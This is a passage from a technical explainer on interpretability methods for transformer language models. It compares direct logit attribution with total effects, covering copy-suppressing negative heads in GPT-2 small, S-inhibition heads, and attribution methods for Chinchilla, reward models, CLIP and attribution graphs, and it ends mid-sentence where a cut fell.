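Attributions for several components always add up to the attribution of the group, but total effects usually don't. In the toy model, head A's total effect is 0.33 and head B's is −0.20. Removing both lowers the logit difference by 0.33, not 0.13, because removing head A has already silenced head B. For two components or groups, Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the joint effect as

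$$\text{TE}_{A,B} = \text{TE}_A + \text{TE}_B + \text{xINT}_{A,B}$$

where the last term, the cross-interaction, is the change in either one's effect once the other is gone. In the toy model it is 0.20. When three or more components are involved, there are further terms for every larger subset.

These terms can be large in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs on sentences with three unrelated names, which lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit supported the correct name when the circuit was intact, with a total effect of 1.44, but opposed it once the circuit was ablated, when ablating them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

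Cross-interactions can also make a group of components more important than their separate effects suggest. In another experiment, GPT-2 small completed sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The team measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects.

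## Negative heads and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (L10H7 and L11H10 in many papers) account for most of the negative attribution in the IOI task. They attend to the correct name, "Mary", and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers because they do the opposite of the name movers.

These heads were puzzling because training adjusts a model to predict text better, so a head that always pushed against the right answer should have weakened or disappeared. Wang and colleagues speculated that the two heads "hedge". A model incurs a large loss when it is very confident in a wrong token, so a head that reduces confidence could lower the overall loss by making those mistakes less severe.

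Such heads are easy to miss because automated searches tend to look for components that help produce a behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that its method found both heads, and counts this as an advantage over ACDC, an earlier automated search that didn't detect them.

### The mechanism

The explanation came from studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words it has already seen. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", this happens in three steps:

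1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a token that already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7, working at the position of "and", attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's write lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including the correct one, "war".

In another of their examples, the text is "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The correct next word is "passwords", and the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe".

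The same steps explain the IOI results. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer. In this task the copied name is always the right one, so a head that suppresses copying always seems to hurt the model's performance.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name movers cause this attention. They replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences that used unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and to the first "John". The remaining gap in attention weight was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

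Head 10.7 also suppresses copying in repeated sequences of random tokens. During the second copy, it lowers the logit of the token that came next in the first copy, which is the token an induction head would predict. It ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads both on this measure and on copy suppression in the IOI task, which is good evidence that its behaviour has little to do with names or grammar.

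The team checked how often the mechanism operates in ordinary text by examining the 5% of predictions where the head reduced the loss most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In a sample of these cases, 80% met all three conditions.

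### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights are the same on every input, so they can show what it would do with tokens that aren't in any test sentence. McDougall and colleagues studied the output side and the attention side separately.

They represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer when that layer has information only about that token. They used this instead of the token's original embedding because GPT-2 small hardly uses that embedding after the first MLP layer. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream at that point lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

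Let $e(t)$ be this representation of token $t$, and let $U$ be the matrix of unembedding directions. If the head attended only to $t$, its effect on all the logits, ignoring normalization, would be

$$U\, W_O W_V\, e(t)$$

This applies direct logit attribution to a hypothetical write. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The tokens that the head suppressed least were mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their", whose earlier appearance does little to predict whether they will come next.

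On the attention side, the head's weight on an earlier position depends on a score, which compares a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. If the current position contains only a prediction of token $q$, and the earlier position contains only token $k$, the score is

$$u_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, e(k)$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the predicted token itself. So when the stream contains a prediction of "love", the head looks for "love".

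GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding directions, so the head might match any two similar vectors, whether or not one represents a prediction. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing $u_q$, which represents a token the model predicts, with $e(q)$, which represents a token that is present. The match was much weaker.

Both calculations assume idealized positions that contain information about only one token. The team also took cases from real text where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, and split the head's attribution by source token. The source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.2% of cases, slightly below the 84.7% calculated from the weights.

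The head often suppressed a related token most strongly. After "America's private prisons", for example, it attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" most. In 42% of the cases, the source token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a variant of the source, such as a plural, a different capitalization or another verb form.

### Keeping only copy suppression

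These results show that the head can suppress copying, but not how much of what it does is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its write and checked how much of its effect remained. They applied two filters to the part of the write that came from each earlier token:

- **The output filter** keeps only the part that lies along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if it lowers the token's logit.
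- **The attention filter** keeps only the parts from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly when it reached the head. It replaces the others with averages.

They compared the model's output probabilities before and after filtering, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then divided by the divergence from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

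$$\text{effect preserved} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{filtered}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The two filters together preserved 76.9% of the effect. The output filter alone preserved 81.1%, and the attention filter alone preserved 95.2%. Among the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the two filters together preserved 88.1%.

The 76.9% is high for a single simple rule, but it depends on the measure. When the team used the change in loss instead, the filtered head kept 82% of the average benefit but only 45% of the average absolute change. The 82% is higher because rises and falls in the loss can cancel. The rule therefore describes the head's overall usefulness well, but many of its effects on individual predictions less well.

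Head 10.7 had the highest score with both filters, but the filters also preserved more than half of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. A head that had nothing to do with copy suppression might not score zero, so we shouldn't read 76.9% as the amount by which the theory beats chance.

Another limitation is that the attention filter selects which tokens to keep but uses the head's real attention weights for them, so the test doesn't check how strongly the head attends to each token. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding directions in the residual stream. This preserved 25% of the effect. Including related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised that to 61%.

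### What remains unexplained

Something besides the predicted token's unembedding direction also affects where the head attends. In the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding direction for "Mary" and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part did slightly more than the parallel part to make head 10.7 attend to "Mary" over "John", and they don't know what information it carries. The account therefore explains what the head does when it attends to a predicted token much better than it explains when and how strongly the head attends.

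It also doesn't explain why training produces such a head. The team considered three possibilities:

- The head reduces overconfidence in general.
- It corrects earlier heads that copy too readily.
- It cancels a side effect of GPT-2's shared embedding matrix, which may make the model tend to repeat the current token.

The third can't be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which don't share the matrix. The second predicts that copying and suppression should develop in a related way during training.

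Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed copying and suppression through the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name in IOI sentences. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling. Several heads were copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.80.

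A head that suppresses the repeated name became active later. At the low point, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention and barely changed that token's logit. Its attention to the second "John" rose to 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% by the end of training, when the head's projection onto the unembedding direction of "John" was −6.22. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only this head's weights in the early model with its final weights, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value.

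Copying came first here, as the second theory would suggest. But the order alone doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop, and Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether suppression came from the training data instead. Like head 10.7, their head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. But that name is the wrong answer, so the head's contribution to "Mary" minus "John" is positive, which means it isn't a negative name mover. The sign of such a contribution depends on which token the head attends to and which token the analyst calls correct.

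### Other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-side calculation for every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative attributions in the IOI task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also found an active negative head in that model, 19.1, but suggests that it may lower the logit of the repeated name directly. That would help the model answer correctly, so head 19.1 would be closer to what Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia than to head 10.7.

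McDougall and colleagues also compared heads across several models and found that those that suppress copying in the IOI task tend to do so on repeated random tokens too. Heads with this behaviour therefore exist beyond GPT-2 small. But most of the detailed evidence is about one head, and the team say they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the other models.

### What a negative attribution means

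A negative attribution means a component's write lowered the chosen output on that prompt, compared with adding nothing. It doesn't mean the component makes the model worse.

Suppose that a model always has to choose between copying an earlier token and predicting a new one. In 90 of 100 prompts the copy is right, and without the head its logit is 5 higher than the alternative's. In the other 10 the copy is wrong but still leads by 1. Now add a head that always lowers the copied token's logit by 2:

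| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Copy's lead when copying is right | 5 | 3 |
| Copy's lead when copying is wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 100% |
| Average loss | 0.137 | 0.075 |

The head has an attribution of −2 to the correct answer on 90% of prompts, yet it raises accuracy and nearly halves the loss, because it helps a lot when the model is narrowly wrong and does little harm when the model is already confident. A researcher who tested the head only on prompts where copying gives the correct answer, like those in the IOI task, would measure a negative attribution every time.

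The head could reduce the loss even if it never changed the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives its top token 99% when it is right only 90% of the time, and gives the remaining 1% to the token that is right the other 10% of the time. Its average loss is 0.47. If the head lowers the top token's logit by 2.4, that token's probability falls to 90% and the average loss falls to 0.33. In this case the head improves only the model's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

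McDougall and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of benefit. Replacing head 10.7's output with its average raised GPT-2 small's loss on web text, mostly through the direct path to the logits. Direct logit attribution therefore measures the right path for this head, even though the sign is misleading on IOI sentences. Head 10.7 also spreads out the model's output and reduces its overconfidence more than any other head, while most heads have the opposite effect. Heads 11.10 and 8.10 have noticeable effects in the same direction as head 10.7.

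In the text accompanying the calibration results, the researchers write that removing head 10.7's direct effect takes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This seems to be an error, because their measurements indicate that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing its direct effect should make the model more overconfident.

These measurements support the guess that the negative heads reduce overconfidence, but they don't show that the heads developed for that reason, because a head that learned to stop bad copying would reduce overconfidence as a side effect.

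Although head 10.7 helped on average, it made the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improved. Other heads also had mixed effects. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 had one on more than half, although both were helpful on average. Calling a head harmful therefore requires averaging its effect over the text the model actually has to predict, not just over a handful of prompts with the same structure.

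### Suppressing a token and erasing a write

Copy suppression lowers the logit of a particular token, while in erasure a later component removes a particular vector by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote. The two can look identical in direct logit attribution.

For example, take a stream with three entries, ignore normalization, and let the first entry be the logit of "Mary". An early head writes (2, 0, 1), where the 1 in the third entry is information that doesn't affect this logit. Here are two possible later heads:

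| Later head | Write | Attribution for "Mary" | What remains of the early write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses "Mary" | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Erases half of the early write | (−1, 0, −0.5) | −1 | (1, 0, 0.5) |

Both later heads have an attribution of −1. The first leaves the information in the third entry intact for other components to use, while the second removes half of it. If a head erased a write that had no effect on any logit, its attribution would be zero. Conversely, a head can suppress a token that many components each support a little, without matching any one of their writes.

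The two overlap when most of the early write lies along the token's unembedding direction. A name mover's write has a large component in the direction of "Mary", and head 10.7 partly cancels this write by writing in roughly the opposite direction. The name mover's write influences where head 10.7 attends, and what head 10.7 writes comes from the position it attends to, rather than from simply reading the name mover's vector and negating it.

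The filtering experiment is consistent with suppression, since the part of the head's output along the attended token's direction accounted for most of the head's direct effect. But the experiment measured only the model's output probabilities, so it couldn't have detected any part of the head's output that erased information without changing the logits.

Because of copy suppression, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so the output falls by less than the name movers' attributions predict.

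### How much of a prediction is opposition

Negative heads are only a few of the components that oppose a prediction. Oskin measured the total opposition in eighteen models, counting each neuron and each attention channel separately. A channel is one entry of the vector between a head's value and output matrices, so each head in GPT-2 small has 64. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's centred logit added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, the sum of all positive and negative terms. In the GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, the ratio was twenty.

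With that much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends on how one counts them. Oskin ranked components by their contributions and asked how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The total can be the net contribution or the sum of the absolute values:

| Model | 90% of the net | 90% of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 |
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 53 | 23,971 |
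| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |

Oskin prefers the net count and thinks most of the opposition is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized.

Both counts are correct, but the net count is easy to misread because it leaves out most of the support as well as all of the opposition. Suppose the supporting contributions add up to 80 and the opposing ones to −70, for a net of 10. Three components that contribute 3 each reach 90% of the net but provide only 9 of the 80 units of support. The remaining 71 units of support and 70 of opposition nearly cancel, leaving 1. In Oskin's own model, if opposition is twenty times the net, support is twenty-one times the net, so the 53 components provide only about 4% of the total support.

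The absolute count is also flawed, because the amount of cancellation within a head depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating a head's channels and undoing the rotation in its output matrix leaves the head's write unchanged but divides it differently among the channels. Neurons don't have this problem, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowered Oskin's net count from 53 to 24.

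Much of the opposition is also the same on every input. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and the deviation from it. The averages accounted for about three quarters of the contributions on both sides in Oskin's own model, half in GPT-2 small, and a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. These constant contributions appear because plain attribution measures activations from zero, and measuring from the average instead would remove them.

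### Can the opposition be set aside?

Oskin tested this by looking for components that specifically hold back a losing token. The test used a hundred pairs of positions in each of six models. Both positions in a pair followed the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicted a different token at each, so the losing token at one position was the token predicted at the other. Oskin compared how strongly components opposed the losing token, another plausible token, and a random token.

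| Model | Losing token | Plausible competitor | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Each number is a token's total opposition divided by its total support. The losing token faced no more opposition than the competitor. Removing the eight components that most opposed each token also had a similar effect on both. In GPT-2 small, the losing token's logit rose by 1.6 and the competitor's by 1.8. The results didn't change when Oskin removed the constant part of each component's contribution.

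This is good evidence that most of the opposition isn't aimed at particular losing tokens. It also supports Oskin's objection to explaining one prediction with tens of thousands of components, but it doesn't justify ignoring every negative contribution.

The sevenfold figure concerns the winning token, whose logit negative name movers lower in the IOI task. The test concerns losing tokens, so it would miss this effect. The test also found nothing unusual in GPT-2 small, where McDougall and colleagues had already identified head 10.7 as suppressing particular tokens. That head supplies only 64 of the model's 46,080 components in Oskin's count, so a total over all of them could easily hide it. The plausible competitor may also be a token from the context that the head is suppressing.

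Oskin's other evidence comes from keeping a few components and setting all the others at that position to zero. In GPT-2 small, a median of six components was enough to produce the same top token, in the cases where the search succeeded and the token embedding alone didn't already produce it. But this doesn't test whether the token's probability stays the same. In the IOI task, the negative heads reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer, so they would appear unnecessary in this test even if they worked perfectly.

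A better test of whether an opposing component matters is to replace its output with its average over ordinary text and measure the loss. Head 10.7 matters by this test, because GPT-2 small predicts text slightly worse after the replacement.

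## Components that act mainly through later layers

Head 10.7 has a large attribution because it writes along a token's unembedding direction. Other components have a direct effect close to zero but still affect the prediction, because later components take their output as input. Almost all of their total effect is therefore indirect.

A component can act mainly through later layers by writing at an earlier position in the text, where its attribution is exactly zero. In the IOI task, head 5.5 acts mainly at the second "John", yet replacing its output in the original sentence had a larger effect than replacing the output of head 9.9, a name mover.

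A component can also write at the predicting position in a direction that only later layers read. In GPT-2 small, 767 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are orthogonal to any given output direction, which leaves many directions for such writes. Suppose an early head writes (0, 0, 2), the logit is the first entry of the stream, and a later MLP layer adds half of the third entry to the first. Direct logit attribution assigns 1 to the MLP layer and 0 to the head, but deleting the head lowers the logit by 1.

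Finally, the write may affect where a later head attends. It then changes the weights that head gives to vectors from other positions, and need not reach the output in any form. This case is the hardest to trace, and the IOI task contains a well-studied example.

### The S-inhibition heads

The name movers have to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" to solve the IOI task. Wang and colleagues traced this difference in attention to four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which they called S-inhibition heads. The S stands for the subject of the second clause, "John".

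Heads in earlier layers, including 5.5, detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and copy this information to the last position. The name movers then use it in their queries, which makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads lower the name movers' attention to "John", whereas a negative head lowers a token's logit. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. Projecting these heads' outputs onto the two names' directions would have given little reason to single them out.

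A small calculation shows how credit divides between a name mover head and an S-inhibition head. Suppose the name mover adds 4 to the logit difference if it attends only to "Mary" and −4 if it attends only to "John". Without the S-inhibition head, both names get the same attention score, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the contributions cancel. The S-inhibition head lowers the score for "John" by 2. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88 and "John" a weight of 0.12, so the name mover contributes 4 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 3.0.

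| Head | Attribution | Total effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head | 0 | 3.05 |
| Name mover | 3.05 | 3.05 |

Removing either head removes the whole logit difference, so each head's total effect equals that difference. The two total effects therefore add up to twice the logit difference, and we can't treat them as shares of it. Direct logit attribution assigns the whole difference to the last head in the chain.

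### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues found a similar chain in Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They averaged attributions to the correct answer letter over 128 prompts and kept the 45 components with the largest values (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers), which accounted for 80% of the total positive attribution.

They then measured each component's total effect by running the model on one question, inserting the component's output from another question, and recording how much the logit of the second question's correct letter rose relative to the other letters. The total effects correlated only loosely with the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team couldn't explain this satisfactorily. L24 H18 (layer 24, head 18) had a small direct effect but one of the largest total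 effects.

To find out why, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching on the heads that output the answer, which they call correct letter heads. They replaced the input to these heads' queries from one earlier component at a time and measured the change in attention to the right letter. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. The results suggest the following steps, all at the last position:

1. L24 H18 attends to the end of the correct answer's text and writes information about it.
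2. The correct letter heads use this in their queries, which makes them attend to that answer's label, such as "C".
3. They copy the letter to the output.

Only the third step produces a large attribution. The model needs a link like this because each label comes before its answer, and attention heads can only attend to the current and earlier positions, so the residual stream at the label "C" can't contain information about the text of answer C.

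The letter that the heads copy also depends on earlier components. Lieberum and colleagues assumed that a correct letter head attended only to a label. They multiplied the outputs of earlier components at that label by the head's value and output matrices, and then by the unembedding matrix. Many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, strengthened the letter's identity at that label, and did so equally whether or not the letter was the answer.

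Both of the team's main measurements would probably miss these MLP layers. The layers' attribution is zero because they write at earlier positions. Patching in their outputs from a question with a different answer would change little, because those outputs hardly depend on which answer is correct.

The comparison of direct and total effects also covered only the 45 components chosen by direct effect. L24 H18 had just enough direct effect to be included, but the comparison would have missed a head with no direct effect, however large its total effect.

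When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 components together, they recovered most of the model's accuracy. The other components may still be important, because the inserted outputs came from a complete run on the other question and so already reflected the effects of every earlier component in that run.

The total effects were hard to interpret. They varied widely between prompts, and some components with a median effect of zero had sizeable effects on particular questions. When the correct answer was B, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect, and the team didn't know why. They considered using total effects to remove false positives from the list, but decided against it.

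### Reward models

A reward model scores a whole response with a single number, and developers use these scores to train language models. Its final step is a dot product between the normalized residual stream at the last token and a learned vector called the reward direction. Attribution works as before, with the reward direction in place of a token's unembedding direction.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared attribution with activation patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 64 components, made up of 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. Nadaf ran each model on the preferred response to a prompt and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on the rejected response to the same prompt. The table shows the rank correlations between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects.

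| Type of preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLP layers had the largest attributions, with the final one highest at 5.60. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP layer (30.31), the second (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest patching effects.

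Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Nadaf computed attributions for about 695 pairs per model, but patching all the layers took about half an hour per pair, and the comparison uses only the first pair of each type. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the individual figures as point estimates.

Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP layer, while nothing can compensate for the loss of an early one. This can't be right for the final MLP layer, because no component comes after it. Apart from the effect of the final normalization, its direct and total effects must agree when both are measured against the same reference and at the same position.

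A mismatch between the two measurements could explain the result instead. The attributions use only the last token, while the patch copies the other response's activations position by position until the shorter response ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the patch never reaches the last token of the preferred response, so patching the final MLP layer can't change the score. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the preferred response receives an activation from the middle of the rejected one.

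The same procedure probably inflates the effects of early layers. Swapping the first MLP layer's output throughout the response replaces much of the information about which words the response contains with information about different words at the same positions. A large change in the score is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence of what that layer contributes to judging helpfulness.

The attributions for ArmoRM involve another approximation. The model scores 19 objectives separately and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, but Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 directions. The results are a reason not to use attributions to rank components by causal importance, but they are weak evidence about how much reward models rely on indirect effects.

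### Neurons in CLIP

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a measure between direct and total effects. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Its image encoder is a transformer that treats each patch of the picture as a token and takes its output from one extra token. The direct effects of the transformer's MLP layers are nearly the same for every image, so measuring them reveals little about what a neuron does.

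Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what a neuron contributes through later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect. Let $v$ be the vector that the neuron writes, $a_i$ its activation at token $i$, and $\alpha_{h,i}$ the weight that a later head $h$ gives to that token when it writes to the extra one. The second-order effect is then

$$\sum_h \sum_i a_i\, \alpha_{h,i}\; P\, W_h\, v$$

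where $W_h$ combines the head's value and output matrices and $P$ is the model's final projection. This treats the attention weights as constants and leaves out normalization. It also covers only paths with exactly one later head, so it omits anything that passes through another MLP layer or through two heads in a row.

To test its importance, they replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one late layer with their averages. The model's accuracy at classifying images was then 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the rest of the model recompute, accuracy was 52.3%, so the ordinary ablation did less damage. (They call this second measurement the indirect effect, but it is a total effect in the sense used here.)

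Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to later components compensating for the ablation. Compensation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the gap combines the effects of every change the ordinary ablation causes in later attention weights and MLP outputs, whether helpful or harmful.

The second-order effects were also easier to interpret. Each neuron's effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction, scaled for each image, approximated it with almost no loss of accuracy. Some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as ships and cars.

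### Tracing contributions back through the layers

An attention head is a linear map plus constant biases when its attention weights and the normalization scale are held fixed. An analyst can multiply an earlier write to the residual stream by that map and then by the unembedding matrix, as Nguyễn did with the embedding of "France". Several methods extend this through all the layers, differing mainly in how they treat attention and MLPs.

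ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, assigns credit for a logit to words in the input. It first splits each attention layer's contribution to the logit by source position. By the middle of the network, the residual stream at each position contains information from several words. The method therefore estimates what share of each position's vector came from each position in the previous layer, with the shares adding up to one, and multiplies these shares through the layers to trace the contributions back to the input.

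In the method's own example, two positions in an intermediate layer add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its attributed contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale as constants, and it leaves the MLP layers' contributions to the logit as separate terms without tracing them to words. The share it assigns to a word measures how much of a vector came from that word, not whether that part of the vector produced the logit. If "upon" supplied half of a vector but a later head used only the other half, "upon" would still get half the credit.

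The evaluation compared the method's rankings with the words that should determine the grammar of a sentence. Each sentence scores 1 if such a word ranks first, ½ if the highest one ranks second, and so on, and the scores are averaged. For GPT-2 small, tracing the credit back helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. In one set of sentences where it was 16 tokens back on average, tracing raised the score from 0.45 to 0.57, while a random ranking scored 0.25. In one case where the relevant word was right next to the prediction, tracing lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.65.

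On IOI sentences, both versions scored a perfect 1.0. The expected word was the indirect object ("Mary" in the earlier example), so a method could score 1.0 without attributing anything to the second "John", which determines the answer. A method can therefore match human expectations while missing this dependence, and the evaluation didn't include interventions that might have revealed it.

### Attribution graphs

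Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. The graph's nodes are the active transcoder features, the input tokens, the most likely output tokens and the transcoders' errors.

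An edge shows how much one feature directly contributes to another. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes along $d_s$, and feature $t$ reads the stream along $e_t$, then the edge is

$$a_s \, (e_t^\top J\, d_s)$$

where $J$ is the linear map from the first feature's location to the second's, through the residual stream and any attention heads in between. The map is linear because the method fixes the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on that prompt. The edge into an output token works the same way, with the token's unembedding direction in place of $e_t$.

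The graph can therefore show a long chain of features that ends in a prediction, including features with no direct effect on the logits. This doesn't require approximating the nonlinear step inside each feature, because the edges into a feature add up to its *input* (apart from constants) and the feature's activation is taken as given. But the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. In the IOI task, it could show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but not the S-inhibition heads redirecting attention from "John" to "Mary".

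The graph omits two other kinds of influence. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace influence back through whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The graph also contains only active features, so if an earlier component matters because it kept a feature inactive, neither that feature nor the suppression appears.

### Including the choice of where to attend

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* also credits components for changing attention. It starts from the target token's unembedding direction at the end of the model and works backwards. At each layer, it adds an estimate of what the layer would pass on to the output to this direction. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the resulting direction at that point in the model. Without these additions, the score would be ordinary direct logit attribution.

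The method fixes the normalization scales and breaks each layer into separate paths. In the models it mainly targets, an MLP neuron multiplies two values, one of which acts as a gate. The method traces each value while holding the other constant, and gives each path half the weight. For an attention head, the value path gets half the weight, with the attention weights held fixed. The query and key paths get a quarter each, and the method traces them with a first-order estimate of how a write changes the attention weights.

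An S-inhibition head can therefore get a nonzero score, but a first-order estimate may be far too small. In the earlier calculation, the head lowered the attention score of "John" by 2. The table shows the effect of lowering it by 6 instead, with the slope measured in the unmodified run.

| Reduction in the score for "John" | Attention to "Mary" | Actual effect | Fixed attention | First-order estimate |
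|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.98 | 0 | 0.12 |

When the name mover already attends almost entirely to "Mary", a small change in the scores makes almost no difference, so the estimate is close to zero. But removing the S-inhibition head is a large change and would undo the whole effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives the query path a weight of a quarter, which would reduce these estimates further, to 0.42 and 0.03.

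The weights are a tuning choice, and the equal split between content and routing was a compromise. When the researchers varied the split on factual sentences, the rankings of components were most accurate with about 80% of the weight on gates, queries and keys. This suggests that much of what individual components do is control what other components pass on, which methods with fixed attention leave out.

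*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares the method with exact activation patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 IOI sentences. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, but it was 0.905 among heads with a real causal effect, where the two methods always agreed on the sign. The paper attributes the low overall figure to about 900 heads whose effects are so small that noise determines their order. The ordinary correlation, which depends mostly on the heads with large values, was 0.80.

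This explanation is reasonable, but the 0.905 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The heads were chosen by their patching effects, which excludes any that the method scored highly but that had little effect when patched. The overlap between the two top-20 lists is a better guide for choosing which heads to study. It was 70%, so six of the method's top 20 weren't in patching's top 20. The baselines for ranking components also didn't include plain direct logit attribution, so it's unclear how much the backward pass improves on it.

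The method also discards interactions between components, so its scores may be wrong for heads that matter only in combination. Because it explains the target's logit, it misses components that make the target more probable by lowering the logits of other tokens. The paper gives the negative name movers as an example of what this leaves out, but they lower the correct name's own logit, so they should get negative scores. A head that lowered only the logit of "John" would be a better example. The method could detect such a head if it started from the difference between the two names' unembedding directions.

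## Writes that later layers erase

A component with no attribution can still affect the output through later layers. Attribution can also overstate a component's effect, because it can be large even when a later layer has removed most of what the component wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that the method implicitly assumes continuity, meaning that a direction written to the residual stream stays there until the end. The total is correct even without this assumption, because if a later head cancels an early write, both terms appear in the final sum with opposite signs. But an analyst who takes the early term alone as the contribution of the head that wrote it is assuming continuity.

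A model may erase its own writes because space in its residual stream is limited. GPT-2 small, for example, has 60 times as many neurons and attention channels as residual stream dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space by clearing out information from earlier layers, which they called memory management.

### The projection ratio

To measure how much of a write is still in the stream, Janiak and colleagues define the projection ratio of a vector $a$ onto a vector $b$:

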